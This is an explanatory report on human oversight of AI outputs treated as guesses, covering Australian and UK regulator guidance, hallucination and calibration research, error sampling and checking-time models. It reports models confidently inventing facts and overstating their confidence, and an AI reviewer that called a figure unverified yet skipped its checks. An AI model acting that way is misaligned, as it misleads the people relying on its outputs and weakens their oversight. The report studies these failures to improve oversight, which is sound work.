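# Human Oversight of AI Outputs Treated as Probabilistic Guesses: How Much, by Whom, and with What Power to Overturn

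## What it means to treat an AI output as a guess

Organisations use AI systems to produce statements about people, such as summaries of customer files, scores for loan applicants, minutes of meetings and rankings of job candidates. Some of these statements are false, and the false ones usually read just like the true ones. Human oversight means that people check the statements before anyone relies on them, and change or cancel a decision when the statement behind it turns out to be wrong.

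Suppose an insurer runs two AI tools on a claim. One summarizes the claimant's letters and gives the claimant's date of birth as 14 June 1983. The other scores the claim 0.8 for likely fraud. A claims handler who takes both outputs as facts copies the date into the customer record and treats the claimant as a suspected fraudster. A handler who takes them as guesses copies the date only if it matches the application form, and uses the score as a reason to look into the claim. Treating the same outputs as guesses changes what the insurer records and what it does next.

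### The Australian guidance

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, tells organisations to work in the second way. Its guidance on commercially available AI products is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than the providers that make one. The regulator released it on 21 October 2024, alongside a second guide for developers of generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC’s Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*.

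Under this guidance, a deployer should design its processes assuming that an output may be incorrect. Its records should show that the output is a probabilistic assessment and identify the data and AI system used to produce it. The deployer should also set up human oversight that treats outputs as "statistically informed guesses", with the type and amount of oversight suited to the context and risk. A human user should be responsible for verifying any personal information that comes from AI and should be able to overturn decisions.

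The OAIC's wording is "a human user", or in one place "a human user within your entity". The OAIC does not itself require the organisation to name that person, and a team whose members take turns would arguably satisfy that wording.

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews or decides each case before the output takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person monitors a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. "Human out of the loop" means that the system acts without anyone reviewing or monitoring individual cases. "Human in command" means that people control the system as a whole, deciding whether, when and for what to use it, and can withdraw it. The OAIC mentions human in the loop and human in command in a footnote and prescribes neither.

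The regulator has since added material on disclosure. On 30 September 2026 it published the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), which concern what a privacy policy must contain when a computer program makes or informs decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty starts on 10 December 2026. A deployer cannot assume that a human reviewer takes it outside this duty: HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the requirements may apply even where a person makes the final decision. (European and UK law has a separate test for whether a person's part in a decision is enough to stop it counting as solely automated.)

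### Where the phrase comes from, and two meanings of accuracy

The phrase "statistically informed guess" is older than the Australian guidance. It appears in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), a chapter of the AI guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO labelled that chapter as old content moved to a new place, so the phrase may be older still. The OAIC does not credit the phrase to the ICO, but it probably borrowed it, since the two passages are closely parallel and the OAIC cites the ICO's AI guidance on another point. The British text may change, because the ICO put it under review when the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025.

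The ICO introduced the phrase to distinguish two meanings of "accuracy". Data accuracy is a legal duty. An organisation must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the personal data it handles is not incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact, and must correct or delete the data where necessary. Statistical accuracy measures how often a system's outputs match the answers in a set of correctly labelled cases. A fraud model that rates 95 people in 100 correctly has respectable statistical accuracy, but it still rates five people wrongly.

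A single accuracy percentage can mislead. In the ICO's example, 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, so a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine message through. The ICO prefers two narrower measures. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, and recall is the share of all real cases that the system flags. Precision matters most to an honest claimant, because low precision means that many of the people flagged are honest.

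The ICO does not demand that every inference be correct. It reasons that many AI outputs are not meant as facts about a person in the first place, and that a record can make this plain. The entry "this claimant committed fraud" is false if the claimant is honest. The entry "the model scored this claim 0.8 on 3 March" stays true whatever the claimant did. For the insurer's two outputs the entries might look like this:

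| Output | Entry that treats it as a fact | Entry that treats it as a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth in a summary | Born 14 June 1983 | AI summary gives 14 June 1983; name and version of the system; letters it summarised; not yet verified |
| Fraud score | Suspected fraud | Fraud model scored the claim 0.8 on 3 March; name and version of the system; claim data it used; no finding made |

The ICO also wants the record updated if the organisation later learns that the input data was wrong, or that the system has a statistical flaw that may have affected the inference. Anyone who may be affected by a wrong inference can ask the organisation to add evidence against it to the record, so that whoever decides next sees both the inference and the evidence.

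A label does not help a reader who accepts the output anyway, a tendency known as automation bias. It may also weaken the effort to get things right. When the ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, a law firm objected that developers might spend less on making their models accurate if disclaimers were enough for compliance. The ICO's account of the consultation, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, also records a dispute over responsibility. Generative AI developers held that deployers and end users were chiefly responsible for the accuracy of outputs, because they alone define the purpose. A financial-services respondent answered that developers remain primarily accountable for quality. A deployer therefore cannot count on the provider to have checked for accuracy.

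Privacy law still applies when an AI output is called a guess. Information about an identifiable person is personal information whether or not it is true, and Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says this includes hallucinations, the made-up facts that AI models produce. Under the Australian Privacy Act, generating personal information with an AI system counts as collecting it, so the organisation must reasonably need the information and obtain it by lawful and fair means. It must destroy or de-identify anything it had no right to collect.

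People can also mistake a true output for fiction. The OAIC describes a training company that used a chatbot to invent scenarios for a course at an Australian prison. One of the scenarios was real. It involved a former employee of the prison and included full names and details from a court case still under way. The company had not checked whether the scenario was true.

### A score and a sentence are different guesses

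The ICO's wording suits systems that infer something about a person, such as their interests or fitness for a job. The OAIC also applies it to language models, where "guess" means something quite different.

A classifier, the kind of system behind the fraud score, sorts cases into categories and can attach a number to each. The insurer can test that number by collecting past claims that scored about 0.8 and checking how many were fraudulent. If about 80% were, the score behaves like a probability, and statisticians call the system calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison with a weather forecaster, whose 30% forecasts should be followed by rain about 30% of the time. Until somebody has tested the fraud model this way, the insurer can't assume that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fraud.

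A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, picking each according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. These likelihoods are not the probability that the finished claim is true. "Born on 14 June" and "birthday: June 14" are true or false together, yet a model may give them very different likelihoods. The reader also sees only one result, not the alternatives the model could have produced or how likely each was. A model with no information about a birthday might give every date in the year the same probability. The date it produces would then have about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but it would be stated in the same way as a date that appeared a thousand times in its training data.

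In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, a widely used open model, for Adam Kalai's day and month of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the model will generate errors:

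error rate ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − miscalibration

For a birthday missing from the training text, sorting is close to a coin toss, so the rate of sorting mistakes approaches one half and the first term approaches 1. The second term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates but only one right date and the answer "I don't know". Pretraining tends to keep the third term small. The error rate for such birthdays is therefore near 100%, even though the proof assumes the training text contains no mistakes.

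As a rule of thumb, the share of such arbitrary facts that a model gets wrong after pretraining should be at least as large as the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, at least 20% of the birthdays it produces should be wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but an ordinary policyholder's may have appeared in one public notice or nowhere, so a model's recall is especially unreliable for private people.

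A claim summary is somewhat different, since the right date is probably somewhere in the letters. The model may still attach a spouse's date of birth to the claimant or get a digit wrong. Kalai and colleagues class output that contradicts material in the prompt as a separate type of hallucination, and they warn that a search tool may not help with it.

Later stages of training should teach a model to output "I don't know", and they partly do. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining problem largely to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is worth making. If a test deducted nine points for each error, answering would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence.

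*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the follow-up in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), includes results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

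The same paper reports an experiment with four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they did not. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's error rate it explains.

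Outputs from better models will still need to be treated as guesses. OpenAI acknowledges in its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. A person's unlisted birthday is one example. The company also holds that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer.

### Measuring how often models guess wrong

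The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, measured only over the questions it fails to answer correctly.

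This rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not as a share of all the answers it gives. Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly. At a rate of 50%, it gets 20 of the other 40 wrong and declines 20, so a quarter of the answers it gives are false. At a rate of 4%, fewer than 3% are. A low rate does not mean that a model is accurate, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In a 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

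*AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) found that all but three of the models tested at its launch were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly and can be wrong on at most 33%, so it is more likely to answer correctly than to hallucinate. But the questions test what a model recalls about subjects such as law and medicine. An insurer that wants to know how often its AI summaries get a date of birth wrong will have to count the errors in its own files.

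### Where the relaxed standard stops

In Australia, the OAIC advises organisations to treat AI outputs as probabilistic guesses in any use that involves personal information. It says 100% statistical accuracy "may not be required", but only if the organisation uses the outputs as guesses and does so in a low-risk context.

The insurer's fraud score fails on risk. The OAIC lists decisions on insurance claims and home loans among the AI uses likely to carry a high privacy risk, because they may have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's rights. The date of birth fails on use, because once the insurer relies on it to identify someone, it is treating the date as a fact, however carefully the record describes its origin. The ICO similarly distinguishes generative AI outputs used for inspiration from those people rely on for factual information.

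A binding rule, Australian Privacy Principle 10, underlies the guidance. When an organisation collects personal information, it must take reasonable steps to make sure that the details are correct, current and complete. When it uses or discloses the information, it must also take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is relevant to the purpose. Which steps are reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, what kind of organisation holds it and how badly an error could hurt the person. The OAIC warns that the accuracy measures it lists, including human verification, may not always amount to "reasonable steps". An insurer could therefore label every score, give a handler the power to overturn it and still be in breach. The regulator adds that if an organisation cannot understand or explain a system's behaviour, using it for decisions of this kind may not be appropriate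 at all.

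## Estimate how often the output is wrong and how much checking that warrants

An insurer that treats AI outputs as guesses still needs to know how often they are wrong. Checking the date of birth in every AI summary mostly wastes a handler's time if one in ten thousand is wrong, but if one in ten is wrong, checking none of them puts many false dates into the customer records. The insurer has to estimate this rate itself, because it depends on the insurer's letters, its claimants and how it has set up the tool.

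### Counting errors in a sample of real cases

To count errors, the insurer needs to define them in writing before anyone looks at the outputs. A date of birth is easy to judge, but a summary can have every fact right and still omit the letter in which the claimant corrected an earlier statement, so the insurer has to decide whether omissions count. It then draws a random sample from ordinary work, and someone compares each output with a record that the AI had no part in making. For a date of birth, that record is the application form or an identity document, not a customer record filled in from an earlier AI summary.

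Suppose the insurer checks 400 summaries and finds 12 wrong dates. Its estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Three errors in 100 summaries would give the same estimate but a wider interval, from about 1% to 8.5%.

Reference answers contain errors too. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) graded three language models on questions about company filings and estimated that 4–6% of the grades were wrong. If a tool gets 3% of dates wrong and the reference answers get 5% wrong, most of the tool's apparent errors may be errors in the reference answers. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, a part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit that is now under review, suggests having several people label the same cases independently and compare results. It also calls for a procedure for settling disagreements.

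The toolkit expects a written test plan that sets out the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for errors. Senior managers should sign off the results before the system goes live. To get a first estimate without exposing anyone to the errors, an organisation can run the tool in "ghost mode", where it produces outputs that nobody uses. (Sampling measures an error rate; it does not make a person's part in each decision meaningful under UK law.)

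An average can hide where the errors fall. Say 40 of the 400 files contain handwritten letters, and 8 of the 12 errors come from those files. The error rate is then 20% for handwritten files and about 1% for the rest. If older claimants write by hand more often, they bear more of the errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), written for EU institutions, recommends regular audits of performance across demographic groups and tests on extreme or unusual inputs. Forty files are too few to estimate the handwritten error rate precisely, since 8 errors in 40 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The insurer should sample extra handwritten files, then give each of them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

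Splitting errors by type also helps. A date with two digits swapped, a spouse's date and a date that appears nowhere in the letters have different causes, and a handler needs a different check to find each one.

Once the results are split, somebody will want to exempt the best-scoring kinds of file from review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how this goes wrong. If an AI tool is right 80% of the time on every kind of task, and a kind counts as reliable when at least nine of ten tested outputs are right, about 38% of the kinds will pass. Those kinds will average 93% in the test because it selects the ones that did well by chance, but their true reliability is still 80%. The remedy is to use half of the sample to choose the exemptions and the other half to measure their error rate.

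The estimate goes out of date when the model changes. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) recommends that organisations have a defined method for testing whether an updated model matches the old one before the update goes live. The simplest method is to run both models on the same labelled sample. The estimate can also go out of date when the inputs change. The EDPS gives the example of a credit-scoring model trained on applications from a stable economy and then used in a crisis. The insurer therefore needs to test the model on fresh cases as well as the old sample. The ICO advises saving earlier versions of a model so that the organisation can go back to one, although a customer of a hosted service may not have that option.

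### Why a vendor's benchmark score does not settle it

An error rate measured on one benchmark may not hold for other questions, even similar ones. Wang ran the same three models on two sets of questions about figures in company reports. On FinQA, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer repeatedly on 19% of the questions. On TAT-QA, whose questions are shorter and need less calculation, none of the models did so on more than 7%.

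A model's error rate can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old or a 45-year-old writer. Claude Fable 5 identified the 17-year-old's answer in 33 of 36 attempts. When Lee asked for the writer's age without providing a list, the same model's estimate for the same text was acceptable 26% of the time. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the matching result to an insurer whose staff will ask the tool to estimate ages without a list.

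A vendor's score for a fraud detector has a further problem, which is that it depends on how common fraud was in the test.

### When the thing being looked for is rare

Take 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The insurer's tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
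| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27%, are right. The other 490 fall on honest claimants, even though the tool clears 95% of them. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraud.

A vendor might test this same tool on 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims. It would flag 90 of the fraudulent claims and 5 of the honest ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. Both figures are right, but the insurer needs the one calculated at its own rate of fraud, and it has to recalculate when that rate changes. If only 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, the share of correct flags falls to about 8%.

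Checking the flagged claims also won't find the missed fraud, because the 20 missed cases are among the 9,330 claims that nobody has a reason to open. If the insurer checks 300 of those at random, it will more often than not find no fraud.

### What a clean sample proves

The error rate can be above zero even when a sample contains no errors. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 300 and q = 1%, that chance is just under 5%, so 300 checked outputs without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of outputs checked approximates this upper limit, which is about 3% for 100 outputs and about 0.1% for 3,000. This shortcut works only when the sample contains no errors. One error in 300 outputs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

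The rule holds only if the checker finds every error in the sample. If the checker finds only 70% of them, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%. The outputs must also be independent. Three hundred dates from 20 files provide much less evidence than 300 dates from 300 files, because one illegible application form can cause errors in every date in its file. The result applies only to the kind of output the insurer sampled and the model version that produced it.

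### Whether a model's stated confidence means anything

Counting errors gives an error rate for a whole class of outputs, but it would be more useful to know which outputs are wrong. Many systems attach a confidence figure to each output, and a user can ask a language model for one. As with the fraud score, these figures are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are right.

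The confidence that language models state has been too high on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models estimated the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and stated the chance that the estimate was close. They put the chance of being within one year at 34%, when it was about 10%, and the chance of being within 20 years at 80.5%, when it was 92%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but by much less than their accuracy did.

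This is a problem for an overseer, because a warning would be most useful in the hard cases. The five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on the lifespan test. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, several of them newer, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so that lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The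 worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models, which is a good reason to retest after an upgrade. The Brier score rewards being right as well as being calibrated, so it does not isolate calibration as cleanly as the benchmark's name suggests.

Lee's experiment is closer to a privacy regulator's concerns because the models were inferring a fact about a person. Three of the six models did no better than guessing, yet stated 73–88% confidence on average. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 67% confidence and 94% accuracy. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Lee used only three texts and picked them because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so the result shows that a model's confidence can be badly misleading for people who don't fit a stereotype, but not how often.

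The most extreme gap between a model's confidence and its success rate comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then try them. It solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after an audit.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
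|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, so its confidence figures have some value as a ranking but are useless as probabilities. Claim letters are very different from unsolved conjectures, and the gap between the two success rates will not be the same size for them. The insurer would still do well to make a similar table, using the confidence figures for the outputs in its own labelled sample.

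A system can also pass the calibration test without helping anyone decide which outputs to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model whose stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy. A summary tool that is right 97% of the time and attaches "97%" to every date is perfectly calibrated, but the handler can't tell from it which dates to check. That requires confidence that is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

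### Sending only the doubtful outputs to a person

When a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, an organisation can save a lot of reviewing by accepting outputs above some confidence level and sending the rest to a person. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a favourable example. The model's error rate was 7.3% across 1,218 test prompts, but 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence. The remaining fifth, which a person would review, contained about 64 of the 89 errors.

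Other systems leave more errors in the outputs they don't send to review. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a method of scoring the reliability of language-model answers. In a financial test, reviewing the lowest-scored half caught 83% of the errors. Of the 571 answers that the method labelled reliable, 27 were wrong. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a system for medical notes sent 27.7% of its outputs to review and accepted the rest. About 564 of the accepted outputs were wrong, close to one in six. A hospital that looked only at the review queue would miss these errors, and the safeguard would appear effective.

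Routing of this kind tends to miss errors that come with high confidence. Wang had each of three models answer the same question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with the original. On FinQA, 15–23% of these confident answers were wrong. Wang then simulated a reviewer who could check 20% of all answers, chosen by confidence signals from the model's output, such as the probabilities it had assigned to its own words. The reviewer would have seen 7–25% of the confident errors, compared with about 20% if the answers had been picked at random. For confident errors, then, this routing was roughly as good as random selection overall and clearly worse for one of the models.

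Wang got better results, 26–40%, by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. Customers of a hosted service can't do this because they don't have access to that activity. A classifier trained on one question set also worked poorly on the other. All three models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the large models that most organisations buy.

Rewording the question may not expose these errors either. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1 mini was wrong with high confidence on 21% of 532 yes-or-no factual questions. Okutomi then ran some of the same questions through three open models with slight disturbances to the input. These models were no more sensitive to the disturbances on questions that had produced confident errors than on those that had produced confident right answers. The evidence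 is indirect because the errors came from one model and the sensitivity measurements from others. Allowing GPT-4.1 mini to decline cut the confident errors to 3% of all questions, but it then answered only 43% of them, which would have left the rest to a person.

A reviewer with limited time also has to choose which doubtful outputs to check first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue for ranking outputs by the risk of error multiplied by how fixable and how serious the error would be. They compared this with ranking by risk alone on 720 constructed answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Both rankings selected almost entirely wrong answers, but the combined ranking selected about 102 that simple rules could correct from the evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

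The gain had a drawback that matters when the outputs are about people. The queue put wrong numbers first because they are easy to correct, and in the breakdown by error type, no answer that overstated the scope of its evidence reached a reviewer. When errors were weighted by seriousness, more error remained than under the risk ranking. In an insurer's files, that queue would send a reviewer the mistyped date but not the summary that turns "I may have left the door unlocked" into an admission of negligence.

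The insurer can reasonably use the model's confidence to choose which outputs to check most closely, but it shouldn't use it to exempt any from checking, at least until it has counted the errors in a random sample of accepted outputs.

### How long to spend on each output

Checking takes time, and past some point another minute is worth less than it costs. Lijo, an independent researcher, works out where that point lies by treating checking as a search. The model uses four quantities:

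- q is the share of outputs that contain an error.
- k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the cost of repairing an error once someone has found it.
- c is the cost of an escaped error, one that passes review and gets used.

All losses are measured in minutes. A checker who spends V minutes has a 1 − e^(−V/k) chance of finding an existing error. With k = 5, that chance is 63% after five minutes and 86% after ten, so each further minute adds less.

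One more minute of checking costs one minute. If it turns up an error, it saves c − R, because the organisation pays for the repair instead of the larger damage. At the start, the chance of turning up an error is q/k per minute. Checking therefore pays when q(c − R)/k is greater than 1, that is, when

q > k ÷ (c − R)

As the search goes on, the chance of a find shrinks, and the checker should stop when the next minute saves exactly one minute. That gives

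best checking time = k × ln(q(c − R) ÷ k)

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error costs ten hours to put right. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 5 in 1,000 outputs |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 8.5 in 1,000 |
| 3% | 6 minutes | 8.5 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8.5 in 1,000 |
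| 30% | 18 minutes | 8.5 in 1,000 |

Above the threshold, a better AI tool saves time but, surprisingly, just as many errors get through (last column), because the sensible checker responds by checking less. An insurer that wants fewer errors in its records at the same stakes should make checking easier. If each date in a summary linked to the line in the letter it came from, k might fall from five minutes to one. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time would then be about 4 minutes, and fewer than 2 errors per 1,000 outputs would go uncaught.

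Skipping the check altogether requires proof that the error rate is under the threshold. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the rate is below 0.85% requires checking 352 outputs in a row and finding no errors.

The error rate in these formulas must be the rate for the kind of output the handler is reviewing. It might be 3% for a date of birth, but it is 73% for a fraud flag in the example above. No plausible set of costs would justify acting on such a flag unchecked.

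### Why over-trust looks faster and costs more

Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but the handlers believe it is 1%. They check each output for under a minute when they should check for 12. Including repairs, they spend about 12 minutes less on each output, so anyone timing the work will record an improvement. But about 85 errors per 1,000 outputs now escape, instead of the 8.5 that would escape with 12 minutes of checking. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add about 46 minutes per output, leaving the insurer with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per output.

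The loss is easy to miss because the claims department sees the saving this week, while the errors surface months later, in complaints or in the claimant's life. Lijo's title comes from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

Too little trust does much less harm than too much. Handlers who overestimate the error rate tenfold waste about 7 minutes per output. An insurer that isn't sure of its error rate should assume a high one.

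### How far to rely on the checking model

The formulas assume that an output contains at most one error that matters, that every repair is sound, that the checker raises no false alarms and that the search follows one particular curve. A long claim summary can easily contain more than one such error. Lijo tried other curves, and the rule for checking time failed under them. The finding about over-trust is more robust. In 12 comparisons, the over-trusting checker never took longer or let fewer errors through.

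The one experiment in the paper used AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check was worth making if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, since in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine figures. When Lijo told it 3% and the truth was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. When told the true rate, it let none through. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then looked up nothing.

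This supports the claim about over-trust and counts against the claim that checking adjusts smoothly. It is good evidence for anyone planning to have one AI system check another, but weak evidence about claims handlers, who get tired and don't work from a written price list. An insurer would have to measure how often its handlers catch errors.

The closest human evidence is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo re-analyses. Consultants did a task chosen to lie just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those without the model were right 84.5% of the time, while those who had it finished sooner but were right 71% of the time, or 60% if they had also received an overview of prompting. Over-trust would produce this result, but Lijo concedes that people would also have checked little if they correctly judged that a mistake in an experiment would have few consequences for them.

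The hardest number to supply is c. The paper does not measure it, and when AI outputs are about people, much of the loss from an error falls on someone outside the organisation. If an insurer loses one hour of a complaint handler's time to a wrong entry in a claim file, c = 60 and the threshold rises to 10%. By the formula, the insurer should then not check a tool that gets one file in ten wrong. But the claimant may lose a payout or carry a suspicion of fraud to the next insurer. If that harm is worth 100 hours, including it in c lowers the threshold for the same tool to below 0.1%.

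Under Australian privacy law, the steps an organisation must take depend on how badly an error could hurt the person affected, so an insurer that counts only its own costs leaves out harm the law requires it to consider. Even an average that includes this harm has limits, because it treats one ruined claimant as equal to a hundred people who each suffer one-hundredth of the harm.

An organisation that can't agree on how much harm an escaped error does can start from the checking time it already allows and use the formula to find the level of harm, in minutes, that would make that time right. With a 10% error rate and k = 5, two minutes per summary is right if an escaped error is as bad as losing about 85 minutes. If the managers believe that a wrong entry harms the claimant more than that, two minutes is too short.

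## Choose the form and degree of human oversight

Once an insurer knows how often an output is wrong and how long a check takes, it has to decide where in the process to put a person. That choice affects what information and powers the person needs. The fraud tool, for example, flags 670 of 10,000 claims, 490 of them honest. A handler who opens every flagged claim before the insurer acts can clear many of the honest claimants. A manager who reads a monthly chart of flags is too late to help them, but may notice that the tool flags one suburb twice as often as its neighbours, which the handler would probably miss.

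### Four places to put a person

| Form | What the person sees | When | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One output and, in a good design, the evidence for it | Before the output takes effect | That output, or the decision that rests on it |
| On the loop | A running system, through alerts, samples and totals | While the system works, or soon after | The system's next actions, and past ones if they are reversible |
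| Out of the loop | No individual cases | Only if somebody complains | Nothing until then |
| In command | The purpose, test results, complaints and costs | Before launch and at each review | Whether, when and for what the organisation uses the system |

A person can be in command under any of the other three forms of oversight. A spam filter can run with nobody watching individual emails, but someone should still be able to switch it off.

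Oversight on the loop works only if the person has time to act. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise what it had detected. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver, who had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was allegedly watching a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. An insurer has the same problem if its system emails refusals at noon and the supervisor first sees them at five.

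### How much the person's answer can alter

People described as "in the loop" can have very different amounts of power. One handler may only be able to stop a refusal, while another can rewrite the decision. Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements by treating the person as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program can consult during a calculation. They count the "real queries", the points at which the person's answer can lead to more than one possible output. Stopping the system does not count, because it produces no output.

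- In **trivial monitoring** there are no real queries. The person can let the system finish or stop it.
- In **endpoint action** there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In **involved interaction** there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The person and the system take turns.

Their example is a route planner. It can offer one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also ask when the driver is leaving and who else is coming, and then perhaps suggest the train.

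Each arrangement corresponds to a standard mathematical object. Trivial monitoring computes a total function, where the input alone fixes the output. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program prepares a single question and returns the oracle's answer. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can keep asking questions. With the same oracle, Turing reductions can solve more problems than many-one reductions, which is the formal basis for Chiodo and colleagues' preference for involved interaction. An organisation can't easily get a more capable reviewer, but it can consult the reviewer more often during the process.

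The argument shows what a person could contribute, but a tired person may contribute far less. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their formal terms, asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions is much the same as offering one choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) options, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list that long.

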